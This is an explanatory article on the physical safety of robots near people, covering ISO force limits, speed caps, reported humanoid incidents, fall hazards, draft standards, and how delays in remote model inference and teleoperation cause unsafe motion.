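Safety standards offer a way to judge how fast a robot can move near people. ISO/TS 15066, the specification on collaborative robots, sets its force limits near the onset of pain. The limit for the chest is 140 newtons when the robot presses a person against something, and 280 newtons when the person is free to move away, which keeps the contact brief. ISO 10218-2:2025, the current international standard for robot installations, has since taken over much of this material.

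A designer needs to know what speed would produce that force. The specification treats the body as a spring with stiffness k. In a collision at relative speed v, the energy that the spring has to absorb is

½μv², where μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R).

Here m_H is the effective mass of the body part and m_R that of the robot. μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two. A spring compressed until it pushes back with force F holds an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal and solving for the speed gives

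v = F / √(μk).

For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 gives a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of its load. Suppose an arm with eight kilograms of moving parts carries a one-kilogram panel, so that m_R is 5 kilograms. (These are round numbers for illustration, as Figure hasn't published the corresponding values.) The reduced mass is then 4.4 kilograms, and the highest permissible speed is

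v = 280 / √(4.44 × 25,000) ≈ 0.84 metres per second.

This is slower than walking pace and could be too slow for the job at BMW. If the robot's hands have to travel a metre in the two seconds allowed for placing a part, they average 0.5 metres per second but peak at about 0.9 during a smooth movement. A factory can avoid this conflict by keeping people out of the robot's reach, which probably explains some of BMW's interest in partitions.

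The panel causes a further problem because the specification also limits pressure. For brief contact with the breastbone, the limit is 240 newtons per square centimetre. If four centimetres of a one-millimetre edge hit the chest, the contact area is 0.4 square centimetres, so the force can't exceed 96 newtons. The permissible speed drops to 0.29 metres per second, and the edge might cut the person even then. A soft forearm doesn't cushion this impact, because the robot is holding the panel in front of it.

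The allowed speed is also lower when the whole robot is moving. BMW Group gives a weight of 60 kilograms and a top speed of 2.5 metres per second for AEON, a humanoid on wheels that it is testing in Leipzig. If AEON rolled into someone's chest as one rigid mass, the same formula would allow 0.36 metres per second. At its top speed, the force would be about 1,900 newtons, or seven times the force limit. The real force would be lower, since a robot has joints and covers that give way, and AEON is designed to steer around obstacles. Even so, the safety of a mobile robot depends heavily on detecting people in time.

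Applying the same formula to Gruendel's figures requires an assumption about the pain threshold he used, because the reports give his forces as ratios, not in newtons. If he used the specification's limit for the forehead, 130 newtons, then twenty times that is 2,600 newtons. With the specification's values for the head (4.4 kilograms and 150 newtons per millimetre) and the arm from the example, a blow of that force would need a speed of 4.4 metres per second. A powerful robot arm could plausibly reach this speed, so the alleged force is not obviously impossible. But the estimate is crude, because a skull close to fracture doesn't behave like the spring in the formula. ISO/TS 15066 sets no limit for brief blows to the head, and its guidance to designers is to prevent them wherever practicable.

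### What a speed cap could have stopped

In this model, force rises in proportion to speed. Whatever the masses and the stiffness, a blow at twenty times the pain threshold would have to be twenty times slower to fall to the threshold. A cap on commanded speed, placed between the policy and the motors, could enforce this without recognising a person or understanding the task. (Whether commands that break a speed limit also predict a failed task is a separate question, for a later section.)

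The cap would have to limit how fast the robot's hand and a person approach each other. Software that clips each joint separately, as in Gupta's version, doesn't directly limit the speed of the hand. If the shoulder and elbow of an outstretched arm both turn in the same direction at one radian per second, with the hand 70 centimetres from the shoulder and 40 from the elbow, the hand moves at 1.1 metres per second. The robot's walking speed adds to that, and so does the speed of a person who leans toward it.

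The reports don't explain what caused the malfunction, so it is unclear whether a cap would have prevented the punch to the refrigerator. If a policy or a test script commanded a fast swing, a cap would have slowed it and probably prevented the damage to the door. If the fault was lower down, for example in a motor controller or a joint sensor that reported the wrong angle, the arm might have accelerated even though the commands looked harmless.

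That second case calls for a separate monitor that measures the arm's actual speed and cuts the power, though it can react only after the arm has started moving. An arm that accelerates at 50 metres per second squared passes 0.84 metres per second after 17 milliseconds and gains another half metre per second for every 10 milliseconds that the power stays on. The monitor is still much faster than a person with an emergency stop button. If that person takes a quarter of a second to react, a hand moving at 4.4 metres per second travels more than a metre in that time. A better emergency stop, which Gruendel says he fought for, might have prevented a second punch but probably not the first.

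A speed cap also does little to prevent injury from an arm that presses slowly against someone. An arm that can hold a 20-kilogram load can push with about 200 newtons while barely moving, more than the 140 newtons allowed for a chest pressed against a wall or fixture. Preventing this injury requires force sensing or a limit on motor torque.

A permanent cap slows the robot even when nobody is near. The usual alternative is to let the robot move quickly and slow it down when a person approaches, but this works only if it reliably detects people. According to Mike Kalil, Gruendel alleges that Figure's robots lacked reliable presence sensing. If Gruendel is right, a cap meant to switch on only near people could have failed to do so, and Figure would have had to choose between a permanent cap and barriers.

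The alleged near-kick is harder to prevent by capping the leg's speed, because a two-legged robot sometimes has to step quickly to keep its balance. A cap could make the kick gentler but also make the robot more likely to fall on the person.

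## Humanoids that fall or strike bystanders in public

China produced more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to an official cited in Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). Some dance or do kung fu at fairs, parks and school events. In 2026, two performing robots hit children in the audience, a third kicked at an engineer in a laboratory, and a fourth lost part of a leg at a conference. No serious injuries were reported.

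None of the reports links these incidents to a VLA or any other foundation model. The two robots that hit children were running choreographed routines, which need separate software to keep the robot balanced. A VLA on a two-legged robot needs such software too. The need to stay balanced complicates any check before execution, because blocking a command can make the robot fall.

### Two children struck during shows

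On 21 March, a robot twirling and kicking inside a cordoned-off area at a show in Shaanxi province hit a boy in the face with its outstretched arm. NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026) reports that the robot continued its "programmed routine" as handlers moved in to pull it away. According to Gazeta.ru's *Танцующиий робот ударил ребенка на выставке в Китае* (2026), it kept spinning and swinging its arms as they pulled. Infobae adds that the arm grazed a second child. The robot was probably a G1, a 1.3-metre-tall model made by the Chinese company Unitree Robotics. The company had not commented.

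The dance was choreographed. According to Mint (2026), the robot approached the audience while swinging its arms and hit the boy as it spun around. The reports don't explain why it came so close. It may have drifted across the floor during the dance, or the routine may have included steps toward the audience that the cordon didn't leave enough room for.

In early June, a G1 in a blue clown wig kicked a boy in the stomach at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's report that he was not seriously hurt and that his mother complained that staff reacted slowly. Lim's *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (2026) describes such shows as programmed and reports that the boy had leaned in close during a spinning kick. Enikos' *Ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ κλώτσησε παιδί σε επίδειξη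 στην Κίνα* (2026) reports that the robot then staggered back a few steps and resumed its programme. The kick also looks like part of a fixed routine that did not adjust for the boy, though neither Unitree nor the organiser has confirmed this.

Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a ten-kilogram object, but that is only the object's weight at rest. The force of a kick depends on the foot's speed and how quickly it stops. If a leg with an effective mass of two kilograms hits at four metres per second and stops over five centimetres, the average force is 320 newtons.

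A month earlier, at a school sports day in the same region, a robot tripped and fell, then threw kung-fu kicks while the children around it backed away. NDTV attributes the fall to the robot "getting confused" by the crowd, but gives no evidence. A simpler explanation is that the robot tripped on the field and its routine kept playing.

### Conflicting accounts from Shaoxing and Hangzhou

A security camera in Shaoxing, Zhejiang province, recorded the laboratory incident on 7 September. HuffPost Greece (2026) reports that a Unitree robot had just begun a motion test when it started a series of spinning kicks, some of them close to the engineer's face, and knocked a phone out of his hand. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) reports that the robot knocked away the remote control, not a phone, and that the engineer dodged a second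 kick. According to the same article, the developers blamed either faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the robot to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and reports that it was supposed to mimic human movements.

It is therefore unclear whether the robot was playing a stored routine, copying a person or acting on some other command. Live copying can cause such a strike. Lam's *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator* (2025) describes a G1 that mirrored a kick by an engineer in a motion-capture suit and hit him in the groin. However, no report of the Shaoxing incident mentions anyone performing the kicks. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) notes that the robot finished with something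 like a bow or a martial-arts pose, which suggests a stored routine that played to its end. If so, the robot may have kept its balance, and the fault may have been that the routine started while someone was standing in front of it.

A Unitree H2-X lost its right lower leg in Hangzhou on 22 October, one day after the company presented the large humanoid, which is intended for security work and emergency rescue. Mint reports that the robot stumbled during a side flip in a kung-fu demonstration. It landed on a padded mat, and the leg separated at the joint. The moves were presumably choreographed, but the reports don't say what an operator controlled. World Journal's *更能打？宇樹機器人發布次日斷腿 網嘲「守護不了自己」* (2026) reports that Unitree had not explained whether a part or the motion control had failed.

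The order of events would help to show whether a mechanical fault or a bad landing broke the leg. Lebanon 24's *روبوت يستعرض مهاراته القتالية… فتُخلع ساقه أمام الجمهور!* (2026), which relays a report by TechNode, says the robot lost its balance on landing and the leg came off when it fell. HK01's *宇樹科技機械人大型奔現翻車！宣傳片踢凹車門 現場騰空自爆飛腳* says in one paragraph that the leg broke on landing and in another that it broke just after take-off. A break at take-off would point to a mechanical fault. A bad landing, however, could have overloaded a sound leg, because a 70-kilogram robot that drops half a metre and stops within ten centimetres exerts an average force of about 4,100 newtons on the floor.

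### How a robot learns to balance

A two-legged robot can't just replay recorded joint angles, because a slightly softer floor or a weaker motor would tip it over. A whole-body balance controller therefore adjusts the motion many times a second. Developers often use a small neural network as the controller and train it in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and a formula scores the results.

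*2025 SURF Final Report* (2025), a student's account of a project at Caltech, lists typical rewards for learning to walk: following the correct direction, saving energy, and keeping the body above a certain height. A simplified reward for one moment might be

r = exp(−|v − v*|²) − cP + b.

Here v is the robot's velocity, v* is the commanded velocity, P is the power the motors use, and c sets the weight given to energy use. The robot receives the bonus b only while it is upright. Training adjusts the network to maximise the expected sum of these rewards over time. A simulated fall usually ends the attempt, so the robot forfeits any later reward.

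For dance and martial arts, developers extract a person's movements from video, correct those the robot could not physically perform, and fit them to the robot's proportions. They train the network in simulation, rewarding it for following this reference motion closely. They also vary friction, weight and delay at random, and shove the simulated robot, to prepare the network for real conditions.

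The network's inputs mainly describe the robot itself. In *A Unified and General Humanoid Whole-Body Controller for Fine-Grained Locomotion* (2025), they are commands, such as walking speed and body height, and proprioception, or measurements of the robot's own joints and movement. A motion sensor in the torso typically measures its tilt and rotation. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Implementation* describes a G1 with a learned controller for the legs and a separate planner for the arms, so the balance software need not control the whole task.

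A controller of this kind can't detect a child. According to Live Science's *Watch new humanoid robot pirouette, pose and pull off deft karate moves*, the G1 has a depth camera and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). But no report indicates that the show software used them to look for people. The robot also can't accurately track its position on the floor without an outside reference. If its feet slip one centimetre per step in the same direction, it will be a metre off after a hundred steps.

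Training with shoves may also explain why the robot in Shaanxi kept dancing while its handlers pulled on it. A balance controller trained this way compensates for a handler's pull much as it does for shoves in the simulator, so a robot that is good at staying on its feet is also hard to stop by hand.

### Hanging from a crane, or pushed too hard

In July 2025, a video showed a Unitree H1, an adult-sized humanoid weighing 47 kilograms, thrashing while it hung from a small crane. The crane then toppled, narrowly missing people nearby. The robot belonged to REK, a company that stages robot fights. REK's founder, Cix Liv, said "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground" (Ngo, 2025, *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*). REK develops robots that people steer remotely with virtual-reality headsets, but by Liv's account the policy caused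 these movements.

This explanation makes mechanical sense. When a standing robot leans forward, the controller can press its toes down, and the floor's reaction pushes the body back. With the feet in the air, the same command only moves the feet, so the tilt remains and the controller corrects again. Larger swings of the arms and legs turn the torso by recoil while the cable pulls on it from above, so each swing can create a new tilt for the controller to correct. Dynamic Business likewise describes a feedback loop. For a controller trained only with a floor under the robot's feet, hanging is out-of-distribution even if the room looks normal.

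Ngo adds that nobody had independently verified the clip and that some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. Liv had asked people to make it go viral so that he could pay for repairs. But he blamed his own team's mistake, and a similar case two months earlier supports the mechanism. An H1 in China was hanging by a cable attached to its head when it began to flail at two technicians. Mediafax's *Un robot umanoid a devenit violent în timpul unei prezentări* reports the organisers' explanation that the cable had interfered with algorithms meant for free movement. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) also attributes the flailing to the robot's rebalancing software, and says it ended only when someone cut the power.

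A hard push can also take a standing robot beyond its training. Someone who pushes a 35-kilogram robot with 175 newtons for a fifth of a second gives it a speed of one metre per second. To come to rest again, it has to put a foot down at a distance of roughly

x = v√(h/g),

where v is its speed, h the height of its centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. With h at 0.65 metres, the step has to be 26 centimetres long. Doubling the speed doubles the step to 51 centimetres, which is a lot for a robot 1.3 metres tall. If the simulated shoves never required a step like that, the controller has not learned to make it. Even a perfect recovery step can hurt someone, because the foot has to land in that place whether or not a child is standing there.

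(A push is also part of a widely shared video from an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, where a humanoid moved toward a customer who had shoved it and made several kicking movements. Adevărul points out that programming, contact sensors or a remote operator could each have produced them.)

### Stopping as a hazard

Cutting the power ended the May 2025 incident because the hoist was holding the robot up. A free-standing humanoid would have collapsed. ISO's draft standard *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers machines with this problem. It defines actively controlled stability as needing active control to stay balanced, so the robot could become unstable without power.

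Locking the joints instead of switching them off doesn't solve the problem. If a G1 stiffens while leaning five degrees past its balance point, it tips over like a pole and hits the floor about 1.1 seconds later. Its centre of mass might be 0.65 metres above the floor when it stands and 0.10 metres when it lies flat. The energy released is then

E = mgΔh = 35 × 9.81 × 0.55 ≈ 190 joules.

The falling robot has about as much energy as a five-kilogram weight dropped from nearly four metres. If it fell like a uniform pole with energy E and mass m, its head would be moving at √(6E/m), or 5.7 metres per second, just before it landed. A real robot would usually bend at the knees and hips, and land more slowly. Even so, an emergency stop that makes the robot fall near a small child could do more harm than the movement it was meant to end. Unitree's H2, which is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 70 kilograms,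 would fall with about 520 joules of energy, assuming the same proportions.

A controlled crouch before the power goes off reduces the energy of a fall. If the G1 lowers its centre of mass to 0.35 metres, only 86 joules remain. This is a category 1 stop, in which the motors keep their power until the machine has come to rest. The crouch requires working motors, a working tilt sensor and a body that is still close to upright, so it is of little use after a cable has snapped in a leg or when the robot has already tipped too far.

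A robot with enough wheels to stand without power avoids the problem. A base that extends 30 centimetres from the centre in every direction can tilt about 25 degrees before a centre of mass 0.65 metres up passes over its edge. For a foot that extends 12 centimetres in front of the ankle, the angle is about 10 degrees. However, the wheeled robot can't climb stairs or do somersaults. A robot that balances on two wheels gains much less because it still needs power to stay up. ISO's draft covers such robots along with legged ones.

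The cheapest protection is distance. HK01 reports that the small print in the H2-X video asked people to stay at least two to three metres away. A rough calculation leads to a similar figure. If the robot needs a time t to notice someone and finish its move in a stable position, the distance should be at least

d = (v_person + v_robot) × t + reach.

The minimum safe distance is 2.2 metres if a child runs at 2 metres per second, the robot drifts at 1 metre per second and takes half a second to react, and its leg reaches 0.7 metres. A fixed barrier has to allow for the robot's drift over the whole dance. The Shaanxi show had a cordon, but the robot still hit the boy. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* quotes the objection to relying on distance that humanoids are valuable because they touch things. That is a serious problem for a robot that works beside people, but a dancing robot doesn't need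 to touch its audience.

### A standard for workplaces

The draft ISO 25785-1 would be the first international safety standard for industrial robots that must actively balance. According to the original proposal, published by BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't cover industrial environments.

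ISO approved the project in May 2025. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, expects publication around May 2028. She told ZDNet Korea (*휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, 2026) that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part, and named falls after a loss of power as a new hazard the standard must consider. The standard has reached the committee-draft stage, when national committees comment on the text, so its requirements can still change.

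ISO 25785-1 would not have applied to the shows in Shaanxi and Xinjiang or the demonstration in Hangzhou, even if it had been finished. It covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. The Shaoxing laboratory might count as such a workplace, but whether the standard would apply there also depends on how the robot was driven and whether it qualifies as an industrial robot.

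For other settings, ISO's draft refers to standards such as ISO 13482, which is also being revised. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed update covers hazard identification and risk assessment but includes no limits or test methods. Jae-Seong Lee, a policy researcher at a South Korean research institute, considers this a problem. His criticism seems justified for falls, because a manufacturer can list falling as a hazard without showing how often its robot falls or how hard it lands. A study group of the engineering association IEEE has also called for new tests of stability and fall behaviour, according to Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*. China is preparing a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids, but Global Times' report on it covers privacy, accountability and emotional dependence, and mentions no rules on falls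 or impacts.

### Checking before the kick begins

A check can sit above the balance controller, where it decides whether the next move of a routine may start, or below it, where it can alter individual motor commands. The lower position is dangerous. During a spinning kick, the robot stands on one foot, so a filter that froze the kicking leg to protect a child could make the robot fall on that child. A check above the controller leaves the controller free to keep the robot upright, but it must decide earlier.

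| Incident | Control, as far as known | Relevant check | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaanxi, arm to the face | Choreographed | Distance to the nearest person | Could have prevented it |
| Xinjiang, kick to the stomach | Apparently choreographed | Distance, before the spin starts | Could have prevented it, unless the boy came close only during the spin |
| Shaoxing, kicks at an engineer | Unclear, possibly a stored routine | Clear area before any routine starts | Could have prevented it if the command passed through the check |
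| Suspended H1, July 2025 | Balance policy, by the owner's account | Weight on the feet | Would have prevented it |
| H2-X, lost leg | Presumably choreographed | Condition of the joints before take-off | Unknown, and none after take-off |

In Xinjiang, a rule requiring 2.2 metres of free space would probably have paused the show well before the kick, because the boy could reach the robot just by leaning in. The check would need a camera or lidar covering every direction, and a neutral stance in which the robot could wait. It would also interrupt the show whenever the audience pressed forward, so an organiser might be tempted to switch the check off. A barrier set far enough back would avoid most of these interruptions.

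A check for the suspended H1 would not have needed any information about the robot's surroundings. A 47-kilogram robot standing normally presses on the floor with about 460 newtons, so software could keep the balance policy from starting until the feet carried most of that load. The check should apply only at the start, since both feet also leave the floor in a normal jump.

A similar rule could have stopped the kicks at the school sports day, though it would not have prevented the fall before them. When the tilt sensor shows that the robot is lying down, the software could cancel the rest of the routine and relax the motors. Unlike a standing robot, one on the ground can usually be switched off safely.

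A check on the H2-X's side flip had to happen before take-off to be useful. If a joint was already damaged by then, the check might have detected unusual play or motor current. Once both feet are off the floor, no motor command can change the path of the robot's centre of mass. The controller can still turn the body and position the legs for landing, and blocking those movements only makes the landing worse.

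## Late commands and human operators: remote inference and teleoperation

A command that was right when the policy computed it can be wrong by the time it reaches the motors. The risk grows when the policy runs on a distant server, which is common because large VLAs need more computing power than most robots carry. A University of Gothenburg thesis, *Assessment and Failure Recovery in Remote Vision-Language-Action Deployment*, studied this setup with an SO-101, the low-cost arm from the Hiroshima trials. The robot sent camera images to a remote cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) running π0.5 or SmolVLA, and kept moving while it waited for the next action chunk.

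The thesis describes failures that don't appear when the policy is tested alone. A chunk of actions can arrive stale, the arm can run out of actions and wait for more, and the scene can change so much that it no longer matches the images used to produce the chunk. In each case, the model may have responded correctly to the images it received. A person operating a robot remotely faces the same delay.

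### Where the time goes

The delay starts when the camera takes a picture and ends when the resulting command goes out to the motors. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) notes that the delay varies with network traffic, the GPU's workload and the length of the command queue, so a controller can't rely on one fixed estimate. Chef Robotics identified three sources of delay on its robot. Inference alone took 55 milliseconds with three camera images and 71 with four.

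The Gothenburg team measured each stage of its pipeline and found that the main bottleneck could move between the network and the GPU, depending on how the software cropped the images and how it joined successive chunks. A rough calculation shows why cropping matters. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 7.4 megabits, which take about 147 milliseconds to send at 50 megabits per second. A crop of 224 by 224 pixels takes 24 milliseconds, at which point the GPU is probably the slower part. (Compression would shorten both times.)

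*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists estimated delays for π0 on different hardware. The last column adds the distance an object moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel during each delay.

| Where π0 runs | Estimated delay | Whole steps at 50 commands a second | Movement of the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer GPU, no network | 31.1 ms | 1 | 0.8 cm |
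| Small computer on the robot | 52.6 ms | 2 | 1.3 cm |
| Nearby server over 4G | 73.0 ms | 3 | 1.8 cm |
| Slow cloud server over 4G | 273.4 ms | 13 | 6.8 cm |

These are theoretical figures, and real systems can be much slower. When Agouzoul timed SmolVLA on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, each chunk took 405 milliseconds. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports only 132 milliseconds for π0.5, a much larger model, on the same type of card. Differences in software probably explain most of that gap.

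### How an action chunk goes stale

Suppose a robot executes 50 commands a second and the total delay is 200 milliseconds, or ten steps. At step 100, the camera takes a picture of a cup on a moving tray. While the policy processes that picture, the arm executes ten more actions from the old chunk. The new chunk arrives at step 110, but its first ten actions were for steps 100 to 109, so the software skips them. If the tray moves at 0.25 metres per second, the cup is now 5 centimetres from where the picture shows it.

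Skipping the outdated actions corrects the timing but gives the policy no newer information. If the arm executes 25 actions before switching again, the last of them relies on a picture that is 34 steps (680 milliseconds) old, and the cup has moved 17 centimetres since then. Skipping also forces the robot to use actions from later in the chunk, as *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) points out, and the policy had to predict those further ahead.

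Wen and colleagues added controlled delays to three VLAs in simulation. When π0.5 had to put a bowl on a plate moving at 0.1 metres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut its success rate from 71.5% to 40.5%. The plate moves only one centimetre in that time, but the robot was already acting on old pictures. It executed five actions per chunk at 20 actions a second, so even without the delay, the last action used a picture 200 milliseconds old. The delay increased this to 300 milliseconds, during which the plate moves three centimetres, about the largest placement error the task allows.

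Dropping a package into a moving basket allows a much larger error (12.2 centimetres), but the robot has to keep up with the basket. In synchronous execution, the arm stops during each inference. At a delay of 200 milliseconds, these pauses reduced π0.5's approach speed by 34%. Asynchronous execution lets the arm continue with old actions while it waits. With the basket moving at 0.1 metres per second, this raised success from 48.5% to 81.5%.

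The choice of server can therefore matter as much as the choice of policy. With a plate moving at 0.075 metres per second, π0.5 succeeded in 95.0% of simulated episodes at the delay of a nearby GPU (about 38 milliseconds), but in only 41.5% at the delay of a slow cloud server (about 218 milliseconds). Each figure uses the best execution settings the team found for that delay.

Delay does far less harm when nothing in the scene moves and the arm waits for each chunk. On a real SO-101 with stationary objects, MolmoAct2 completed all five runs in every set-up, even with delays of up to 467 milliseconds. If the arm keeps moving instead, its own movement makes the picture outdated. In simulation with an almost stationary basket, a 250-millisecond delay lowered π0.5's success rate from 93.0 to 76.0% under asynchronous execution, but only to 91.0% when the arm paused.

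### When two chunks disagree

Each new chunk is predicted afresh and may not continue the motion the arm has already begun. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give the example of an arm whose old chunk takes it over an obstacle and whose new chunk takes it underneath. Either path would work, but the arm is already on its way over when the new chunk arrives.

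If the two paths are four centimetres apart at that moment, switching within one 20-millisecond step requires a speed of 2 metres per second. Reaching that speed from rest in the same step would take an acceleration of 100 metres per second squared, about ten times that of gravity. The arm can't follow such a command accurately, so it jerks toward the new path and may end up in a situation unlike those in the model's training data.

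According to *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026), such jumps also occur when the robot pauses for each chunk, but asynchronous execution makes them worse. The longer the delay, the further the old chunk moves the arm from its position in the policy's last observation.

Averaging the two chunks could steer the arm into the obstacle, just as plain regression would carry the cup into the bottle. When Black and colleagues tested averaging on a real robot with 100 or 200 milliseconds of added delay, the arms oscillated so strongly that the robot's protective stop halted them.

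### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues' alternative, real-time chunking, is based on inpainting, an image-editing technique in which a model fills in the missing part of a picture to fit the rest. The method keeps unchanged the old actions that the robot will execute before the new chunk is ready, and generates the remaining actions to fit them.

With a chunk of 16 actions, a delay of four steps and five actions executed per chunk, the fixed part is four actions long. The next seven actions overlap with the old chunk but can still change, and the last five are entirely new. Flow matching, as described earlier, turns noise into a chunk over several steps. If x is the current blend of noise and motion and v is the network's output, the computer can estimate the finished chunk at any step:

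Â = x + (1 − τ)v.

It then compares Â with Y, the remaining actions of the old chunk, and adjusts the generation to reduce the weighted difference W(Y − Â). The weight W is 1 for the four fixed actions, falls from 0.71 to 0.01 over the next seven so the motion can depart gradually from the old plan, and is 0 for the last five.

The team tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on a two-armed robot in 480 episodes, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. The extra calculation raised the model's inference time from 76 to 97 milliseconds, but the robot still worked faster because it no longer paused. Its throughput (the share of a task completed per unit of time) did not fall when the team added up to 200 milliseconds of delay, while the throughput of the robot that paused fell steadily. Final scores were also clearly higher with real-time chunking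 in the candle task, which allowed no second attempt. These are the developers' own results, with ten trials per task for each method and delay.

A robot can move smoothly and still be slow to respond to changes around it. At the longest delay in these tests, the fixed actions covered about 16 steps, or 320 milliseconds. If someone reaches into the arm's path during that time, real-time chunking can't change those actions, and it also pulls the next few toward the old plan. A separate safety layer has to be able to interrupt all of these actions.

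Agouzoul's comparison suggests that fresh information matters more as delays grow. In Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator, real-time chunking barely outperformed plain switching at the longest delays, of up to 15 steps. Another method, A2C2, adds a small network that corrects every action using the latest observation. With shorter chunks, A2C2 solved more than 90% of tasks at a delay of eight steps, while plain switching solved less than 40%.

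Real-time chunking also did badly in Agouzoul's LIBERO tests with SmolVLA, where its success rate fell from about 75% without delay to 20% with a 20-step delay. The comparison may be unfair, because the robot executed all 50 actions in each chunk, while the method as Black and colleagues describe it needs some unexecuted actions from the old chunk to guide the new one.

The method can also be hard to run well on cheap hardware. Truongcao, Nhu and An used it to handle garlic bulbs and walnuts in *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation*. They had to reorganise how the software ran inference and control in parallel, which made the arm faster and steadier than it was with the basic version.

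### Clearing the queue after a failed grasp

Even a chunk that arrives on time becomes outdated if the gripper misses its object, because the remaining actions were planned for a gripper holding that object. The Gothenburg thesis addresses this with a program called Failure-Aware Recovery (FAR), which compares the gripper commands waiting in the queue with the gripper's actual position and motor load. If the gripper should be holding something but the readings indicate that it is empty, FAR deletes the queued actions, makes a short recovery movement, resets the server's record of the situation and requests a new chunk.

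This requires no additional sensors or training, and it also works when objects slip out later. In scripted tests where a person deliberately caused empty grasps, FAR raised task success from 32 to 100% for π0.5 and from 40 to 82% for SmolVLA. It added almost no delay. Success also improved overall on the real robot and on most of the LIBERO suites.

FAR would probably do worse in ordinary use than it did under interference. If a person causes the miss, the policy's aim may have been fine, so a second attempt has a good chance of working. FAR would also detect repeated misses like those in the Hiroshima trials, but a new chunk from the same policy could contain the same error.

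FAR is also limited to failures that the gripper can sense by touch. It would not detect that a stale chunk was about to drive the arm into a moving tray.

### How delay misleads an operator

A person steering a robot watches the gripper's distance from the target and corrects it. In a simple model, the operator moves the gripper at a speed proportional to the distance they see, which is the distance some time ago:

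dx/dt = −k x(t − T).

Here x is the remaining distance, k is how forcefully the operator corrects, and T is the total delay, including the operator's reaction time. If kT is less than 1/e (about 0.37), the gripper approaches the target without overshooting. Above 1/e it overshoots and swings back, and above π/2 (about 1.57) each swing is larger than the one before.

Take an operator with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a k of 1.5 per second. Without any delay in the link, kT is 0.3 and the motion is smooth. A link delay of 0.3 seconds raises it to 0.75, so the gripper overshoots before it settles. With a full second, kT is 1.8 and the swings grow. Real operators can anticipate the delay, or make a short movement and wait for the picture to catch up, so they usually avoid the last case by working slowly. (The Siemens team had to reduce a milder form of overshoot when it recorded its demonstrations.)

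Differences between the operator's body and the robot's cause other errors. If the operator's arm reaches 70 centimetres and the robot's only 55, copying the hand's position directly takes the robot to its limit while the operator is still reaching. Scaling the movement down solves this but changes the distances the operator is used to. Many robot arms can also hold the same hand position with the elbow in different places, so an operator who sees only the gripper may not notice the elbow moving toward a glass.

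A motion-tracking system can also lose sight of the operator's hand, for example when one hand covers the other. If the system keeps reporting the last known position and then finds the hand again 15 centimetres away, the command jumps by that distance, even if the operator moved slowly. At 50 commands a second, the robot would have to move at 7.5 metres per second to follow the jump.

### Who was controlling Optimus in Miami?

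In early December 2025, a Tesla Optimus humanoid fell over while handing out water bottles at a company event in Miami. BGR's *Tesla Optimus Robot's Public Failure Has To Be Seen To Be Believed* describes a leaked video in which the robot knocks over bottles, raises its hands toward its face and falls backward. Tesla had called the event "Autonomy Visualized", and the robot was supposedly working by itself.

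Many viewers thought the gesture looked like someone taking off a virtual-reality headset, which would mean that a remote operator had been in control. BGR and Clubic's *Le fiasco viral d’Optimus rappelle que la robotique de Tesla a encore* both mention that Tesla had used hidden operators at an event in October 2024, which makes the theory plausible but is not evidence about Miami. Neither Tesla nor its chief executive, Elon Musk, had commented when BGR published its article. Musk's earlier statement that Optimus's kung fu was "AI, not tele-operated" referred to a different demonstration.

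The gesture doesn't prove that a person was controlling the robot, because a learned policy could have picked it up from demonstrations if operators sometimes took off their headsets before the recording ended. Nobody has shown that this happened either. A log of whether each command came from a policy, a script or a person would settle the question, but Tesla has not released one.

If an operator did remove the headset, software could have kept the robot from copying the gesture. Many headsets can detect whether someone is wearing them. When that signal disappears, the robot could stop copying the operator's hands while its balance controller keeps it standing. This may not have prevented the fall, since the video doesn't show whether the arm movement caused it.

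### Handing over control

Remote staff often take over only when a policy gets stuck, as they do for Ultra's packing robots. *Recova* (2026) describes a system that attempts a recovery before handing control to an operator. During a task, a monitor checks every ten seconds whether the scene needs correcting. If it does and the robot has learned a suitable recovery skill, the robot tries it once, for at most 50 seconds, then holds still while the monitor checks the result. The operator takes control if the attempt fails or the robot has no suitable skill.

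With these settings, a person can take more than a minute to arrive after an error. That delay is acceptable if a block has fallen over, but much too long if a gripper has closed on someone's hand.

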